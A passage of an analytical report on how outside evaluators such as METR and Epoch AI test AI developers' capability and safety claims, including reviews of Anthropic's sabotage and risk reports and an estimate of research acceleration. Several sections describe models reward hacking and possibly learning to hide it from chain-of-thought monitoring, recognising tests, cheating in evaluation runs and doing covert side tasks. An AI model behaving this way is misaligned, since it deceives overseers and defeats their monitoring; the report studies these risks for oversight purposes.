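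Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. They also describe a simulation inconsistently, writing in one place that ten private versions raise the best score by about 100 points and in another that twenty raise it by about 50. The experiment with two identical copies is better evidence because only luck could make their scores differ.

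Epoch AI's GPQA comparison also includes Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released after this private testing, and its published score there was not significantly too high. Rerunning one benchmark doesn't show what a developer did on another. Chatbot Arena's scores already came from an outside organisation, and that organisation's own rules allowed the selection. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions.

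### When the developer corrects the record

Developers themselves sometimes announce that a benchmark score means less than people think. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers long used to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

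Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while familiar problems make them look better. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be most common, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. OpenAI may have lost little by abandoning the benchmark, because the leading models' scores were already close together, but the audit cast doubt on OpenAI's own past scores as well as its competitors'.

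METR has also pointed out that project maintainers would not merge many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Even an accurate score on the benchmark could therefore overstate how much useful programming a model can do.

### Whether AI makes people faster

Some of the most important capability claims are about how much AI speeds up skilled work, above all AI research. Part of the evidence is workers' reports of their own productivity, as in an Anthropic survey of its staff. METR has tested how reliable such reports are.

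*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not raise their apparent output by encouraging them to split work into smaller tasks.

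The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted time savings, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed they had made, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than of how much AI slowed them down. The trial did not test any AI company's published claim, but it is relevant when a company asks its employees how much AI helps them, because their answers rely on the same kind of judgement.

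The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models, and worked on large, mature projects with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up even these programmers.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. This time AI appeared to help, cutting task times by an estimated 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, however, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

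METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. More programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it estimated, but calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the change. In a later progress report, METR sounds more confident, writing that the data suggests "material acceleration".

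Anyone who still cites the 2025 slowdown as a fact about current AI is therefore overconfident too. The finding about self-reports is more lasting, and METR has tried to improve such reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time without it but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

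Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's staff, who were familiar with the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had answered tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and used only one task. It also compared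 one model with another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

### Whether agents can do the research themselves

A larger claim is that AI agents will soon do AI research on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of the most detailed figures from a developer. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI itself says that people remain central to its research.

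Success on short tasks doesn't show that an agent can carry out a whole project. Some groups have tried to show that agents can do so by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The company Sakana submitted three to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such papers are cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

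Kirgis and colleagues used a different test, called a shadow evaluation. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

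Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring different methods but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money does not explain the result.

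The agents did much better at engineering. They debugged their computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, though humans intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Twelve of the study's co-authors, who were outside experts, had made predictions before the experiment. Most doubted that the papers would be good enough, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering underestimated the agents, expecting them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

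The judges could have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also a very small sample. But both judges were confident in their verdicts, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, went wrong in much the same ways. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

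These results are consistent with OpenAI's figures, because an agent can complete many tasks that take a few hours and still be unable to decide which experiments are worth doing. But they are a reason not to treat success on those tasks as evidence that agents can run a research project. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that work consists of improving measurable scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

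Outsiders can show that a developer's number means something different from what people assume, even when they can't verify the number. They do this more often than they show that a number is false, which they seldom do. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepted that figure and worked out what it implied under standard economic assumptions. He concluded that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, a large effect, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in code might suggest.

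## Do outside reviews make developers' written safety arguments more accurate?

Outside reviewers have improved Anthropic's written safety arguments and led it to correct at least one important fact, but METR's reviews have not overturned any of the company's conclusions about risk. METR, which has the longest public record of this work, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports four times between October 2025 and October 2026. Each time, it objected to parts of the argument but agreed that the risk was low.

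### How METR grades an argument

METR picks out a report's main claims and grades them on up to three criteria. The first, adequacy of information, is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily fill by sharing a little more. The second, analytical rigour, is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer's confidence matches the evidence. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, and METR may consider evidence from outside the report when deciding this. METR can therefore agree with a claim that it grades poorly on rigour.

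METR also sorts the issues it raises by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about some claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026. Fixing minor and significant issues improves a report's argument without changing its conclusion.

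### A question that exposed a mistake

Anthropic's 2025 report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model corrupting safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic's case rested on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

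The claim about hidden reasoning depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model may learn to stop writing about it while cheating as much as before. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in this way. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

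This is the clearest example in these reviews of an outsider correcting what a developer believed, as well as what it published. METR didn't need to run a test because it knew which assumption the argument depended on and asked about it twice.

The new information weakened Anthropic's argument. METR thought that Opus 4 might be able to do simple things, such as recognising a test, without writing down any reasoning. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, so it did not rule this out. METR concluded that Anthropic "may be overconfident" about how the model tends to behave and how reliably monitoring would catch it.

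The review was detailed enough to question a specific inference about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Anthropic had trained the model not to do this, but the model might have learned only to hide it. Anthropic argued against this possibility on the grounds that mentions of cheating in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as the cheating it caught in the model's code. If the model had been learning to hide its cheating, Anthropic reasoned, the mentions would have fallen faster. METR replied that it wasn't obvious what relative rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide, so the evidence was weaker than Anthropic had made it sound.

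METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. The total fell by 11, but some of the remaining issues were new, so more than 11 of the old ones must have gone. METR credits Anthropic's revisions with resolving many of them. The counts are only a rough measure of improvement, because a small gap in the evidence counts the same as any other minor issue, and Anthropic also fixed some problems that METR had raised in conversation.

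METR had to take much of what Anthropic told it on trust. It wanted to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. A reviewer in this position is much more likely to catch honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

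### Objections that disappeared in private

Anthropic revised its report during METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the report on February 11, sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and received a revised report on March 3. METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review.

One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had focused mainly on dangerous goals that arise from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, although such goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Ideally, a test could falsify that statement. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version.

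METR dropped other objections because Anthropic answered them in private. For instance, METR had objected that Anthropic could have checked whether the model put its decisions to cheat into words during one set of tests. Anthropic replied that the model generally did. This made METR's opinion better informed but did not improve the published argument, so other readers have to trust that the answer was good.

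Private correspondence could also reveal errors. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and published a worryingly high score. It told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. Both reactions make sense, because an error that exaggerates danger is reassuring about that result but also suggests that the testing is less careful than it looked.

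METR's largest remaining disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR rated its agreement as "uncertain". It suspected that the model could recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and it listed bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. None of this was close to a coherent plan for sabotage, but if the assessment had missed some misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

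Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen members of staff

METR's next review covered a different danger, that a model might automate scientific research and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic's models were scoring too near the top of most of its tests for the results to settle the question, so it relied on a survey of 16 staff members.

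According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people's answers implied a real chance of this, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

| | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
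|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the person believed the model didn't meet the threshold.

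The survey's lowest answer option, "under 50%", was a bigger problem than the miscount. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, all 16 would have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting respondents write in any percentage.

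The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers had all clearly said no, as many as about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic had also contacted only the people whose answers implied more danger. The follow-up could therefore move the result only toward less danger, because it would have missed any misunderstanding among the other 11. METR considered this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but they gave it no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. METR also thought the wording might have influenced the answers, since the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

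METR also doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its 2025 productivity trial. But the programmers in that trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the survey would have exaggerated the danger rather than hidden it.

Better survey questions would have fixed only part of the argument. Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. METR pointed out that AI progress could become dramatically faster without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR returned to this question in its November 2026 review, with far more access to the company. Anthropic had also assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and METR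 wanted it to explain why.

METR published two versions of the May review. The original judged the report as METR had received it and listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version omitted that issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It also omitted a minor issue, that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by dropping the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question. Without those two issues, METR raised its grade for adequacy of information to "sufficient". METR kept its objections to the reasoning and recommended that readers use the original.

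METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it was persuaded by its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research, rather than by Anthropic's argument. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone.

### What a reader can find without private access

An outsider could find most of the problems with the survey without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document it published about the model's tests and behaviour, and METR used that card in March to argue that Anthropic was overstating the result. Only private correspondence revealed that one person had never directly answered, and METR had to see the questionnaire to learn that the lowest answer was "under 50%".

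In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, used only public documents to argue that reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The models often did well on the tests, and the companies usually failed to explain why such results should count as evidence of safety. A critic who relies on public documents can find gaps in an argument but can't tell whether the developer has a good answer that it never published. METR could ask the developer, and it sometimes withdrew an objection after hearing the reply.

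### A lighter review of a longer argument

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's new report also covered newer models, so the change doesn't show that the February claim was wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes it one of its main claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the new models and the company's alignment assessment. In each of these four claims, the report describes such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

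Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share the same weakness. Suppose each of the four pieces alone cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If they were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. If they all depended on one assumption, such as that models don't recognise tests, together they might cut the odds little more than one piece would. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR had been pressing that point since 2025 and may have influenced Anthropic, but the company also has an internal team that reviews its risk reports, so it is hard to tell which of them led it to list this limitation.

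In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The review appeared more than two months after Anthropic published its report, too late to improve the version most people had read.

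A review of this kind can't catch a problem that the documents leave out or that lies outside its scope. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its filters that block help with biological weapons switched off for contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own August report. METR's May review had not covered the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A careful reading of those sections probably would not have exposed the gap if Anthropic's staff had not yet noticed it.

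### How often reviewers changed something

The clearest factual correction concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. The miscounted survey answer was probably corrected too, since METR expected Anthropic to fix it. Both errors made Anthropic's safety case look stronger than it was. An overconfident developer would tend to make errors in this direction, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

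Outside reviews improved developers' arguments more often than not. Anthropic improved its reasoning during the reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI changed its training method after outsiders criticised its tests of gpt-oss. In the May 2026 review, however, METR expected changes only to how Anthropic described its survey, and every significant objection to the reasoning remained.

None of the five outside reviews is known to have changed a developer's conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all four of its reviews, and OpenAI did not report changing its verdict on gpt-oss.

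### Whether agreement means the developer was right to be confident

METR's agreement is a real reason to think that Anthropic's conclusions were true, because METR had private evidence, spent weeks or months on most of these reviews, and was willing to publish harsh criticism. This lends some support to the natural reading of the record, that Anthropic was well calibrated all along and METR made only minor improvements to its reports.

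However, METR's agreement does not by itself show that Anthropic's confidence was justified when it made its claim about automated research in February. METR agreed in May partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months. That use is good evidence for the claim, but Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model.

METR considered whether Anthropic knew more than it had written down. Anthropic privately shared further analysis of how its staff used the model, along with examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found that this made a meaningful difference. But METR still needed evidence from outside the company before it would call the risk very low. By METR's judgement, Anthropic was therefore overconfident in February, although its claim was probably true.

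Another possible explanation for so much agreement is that Anthropic had the right to block publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews, so the public might be seeing only the favorable ones. This is unlikely for March and May, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if none appeared. METR also reports that it did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication in October, and that the one passage it reworded for confidentiality in March did not affect its main conclusions.

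The conclusions were also vague enough to make agreement easy. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". METR called it "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. Neither organisation gave a number, so they could have agreed on the wording while estimating very different probabilities.

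## What did outsiders find when they spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic?

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a phrase Brinsa quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's work showed that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private, but not that the August claim was false.

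### What Anthropic had claimed

In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the ways AI could speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic's August report addressed that possibility. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged, but did not believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It rated the risk from automated research as low. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because the models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

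The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The policy includes an early warning threshold for AI research, which Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The 2025 version defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year. It measured progress by the gain in the best model's effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) and used the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 as the baseline. A company can cross this threshold while its current models are still safe. The worry is that faster progress leaves less time to notice dangerous abilities and prepare for them.

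"A factor of two" can mean two things, however. It can compare research with AI to the same research without it, which is how Benzinga reports the August claim. It can also compare the current pace of progress with an earlier one, as the 2025 definition did. A company might double its pace partly by hiring more people or finding better methods, in which case AI would account for only part of the increase.

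Anthropic published more figures while METR was working. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 times from the card for another model, Haiku 5.5. Readers of the system cards therefore already knew that Anthropic believed its progress had accelerated a great deal.

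### What METR could see

METR began on August 12th, two days before Anthropic published its risk report, and finished on October 29th. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To analyse the data, METR mostly used free model access provided by Anthropic.

According to its own summary, which Zvi reproduces, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and historical records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also saw headcounts, lines-of-code counts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about fifteen interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones.

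In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also relied a good deal on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. Their help probably made the assessment much better, but if they had misunderstood something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

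The unreleased models were probably the most valuable thing METR saw. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones under the code names METR used. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The internal models' scores make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the arrival of Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it did.

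### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the online forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. This implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

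| METR's estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The main estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Its confidence interval excludes 1, so progress very probably sped up. But the interval includes 2, so the benchmark results are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two. The interval also depends on how METR analysed the data, and other reasonable choices gave results as low as 1.1.

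The figure of 1.4 fits METR's conclusion least well, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like acceleration.

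METR limits its overall judgement to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models may have improved less at messier work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents did the engineering well and the research badly, which is a reason to take this limit seriously. METR's staff did not fully agree among themselves, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, although most of those who worked on the assessment settled on about two.

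A sceptic can accept METR's data and still fit a different trend to them. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. dprkay accepts that the data rule out a jump alone. Two of the unreleased entries share dates with public models, and dprkay suspects they are other versions of those models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. A slope of 1.63 is still inside METR's interval, so the disagreement is about the size of the acceleration, which matters a great deal when the threshold is two.

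Before METR's assessment, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, suggested a simpler explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview might owe its scores to a larger model and more computing power, in which case progress would later slow down again. The blog found no reliable estimates of how much computing power Anthropic had used, and only someone with inside access could settle the question. METR could look at the company's records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The blog also suspected that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. That suspicion is harder to dismiss, because METR's main estimate relies on an index that Anthropic maintains.

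### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and does not yet do much of it alone, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, people who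 write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

Anthropic has sometimes made the same point about its own numbers. Its *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Anthropic was less careful with a spring survey result showing a fourfold gain from Mythos, which it described as consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. METR's estimate for the whole company is well below four, but it measures something different, so it can't show that Anthropic's figure for individual productivity was wrong.

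### Was the August claim wrong?

Anthropic's claim concerned the models it had on July 15th, while METR's estimate is for October and draws on models that finished training after July. If the pace was still rising over the summer, that increase explains part of the gap between the two numbers.

They may also measure different things. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR's central figures have it, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have made research in October about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2), which is less than double. For AI to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7, which is within the range METR considers possible. This calculation ignores the help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the true multiple is probably somewhat higher than 1.7.

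The private version of the August report is better evidence about the claim, because it has the same date and author. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

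Because 1.97 is less than two, Anthropic's private best guess was technically consistent with what it published. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was clearly below the line, when the company thought it might be above it. The public claim was overconfident even though the people who wrote it apparently were not. Their doubt mattered because the company had chosen to place a warning at a factor of two.

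In its companion review of the August report, METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the July 15th models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give notice before the risk becomes high. Anthropic had also used the word "plausible" in private, so on this point METR made public a doubt that Anthropic had kept to itself, rather than correcting what Anthropic believed.

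Cotra went further than her employer. Zvi quotes her as writing that, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". She was describing her colleagues' work, and she did not limit her comment to July. Her reading is reasonable if the policy counts acceleration from any cause, but less secure if it counts only AI's contribution. The answer also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the 2025 version of the policy used 2018 to early 2024.

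### What readers have to take on trust

Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In September, Cotra had argued that scientists should have to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on difficult questions. She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident had come fairly close to this standard, but METR concedes that its Anthropic assessment did not.

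METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another team with the same evidence might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5. Zvi reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make publicly. He may be right, but evidence this ambiguous would not necessarily strengthen METR's case.

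The problem is worst for predictions. METR saw no evidence that limits on data, computing power or new ideas would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this assessment, and METR is not confident in it because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detail. Zvi nevertheless suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. That extrapolation holds only if the limits don't seriously slow progress, and neither he nor his readers can examine the evidence for that. A careful outside assessment can therefore make readers overconfident if they remember the finding but forget how unsure the evaluators were.

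McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in the post that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because if rapid progress is the danger, publishing what drives it could make it worse. But the argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't tell which redactions it justifies. Zvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, though he would have liked fewer, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

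McCandlish also wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He did not answer METR's complaint that the August report had understated the acceleration. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy. That analysis will be a useful test of METR's influence, since Anthropic will have to choose between "less than two" and something closer to what it had written in private.

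Anthropic had little commercial reason to suppress METR's main finding. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. METR also published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report. Still, a finding that the company's progress had stalled would have been a harder test of its willingness to let outsiders publish.

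### Whose expectations changed

The evaluators may have learned the most from the assessment. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This account is secondhand, and METR's staff did not all think alike. Kwa had already suggested in a July note for METR that individual researchers were gaining a lot, although that would not necessarily double the pace of the whole company.

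If Zvi is right, METR's estimate deserves somewhat more trust, because its staff were not trying to confirm what they already thought. It also means that some of the best-informed outsiders had been further from METR's eventual answer than Anthropic was. A reader in August would have expected a large speed-up, of somewhat less than twofold, based on Anthropic's public report, but hardly any based on the evaluators' intuitions.

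## Do outside tests find dangers that developers' own tests missed?

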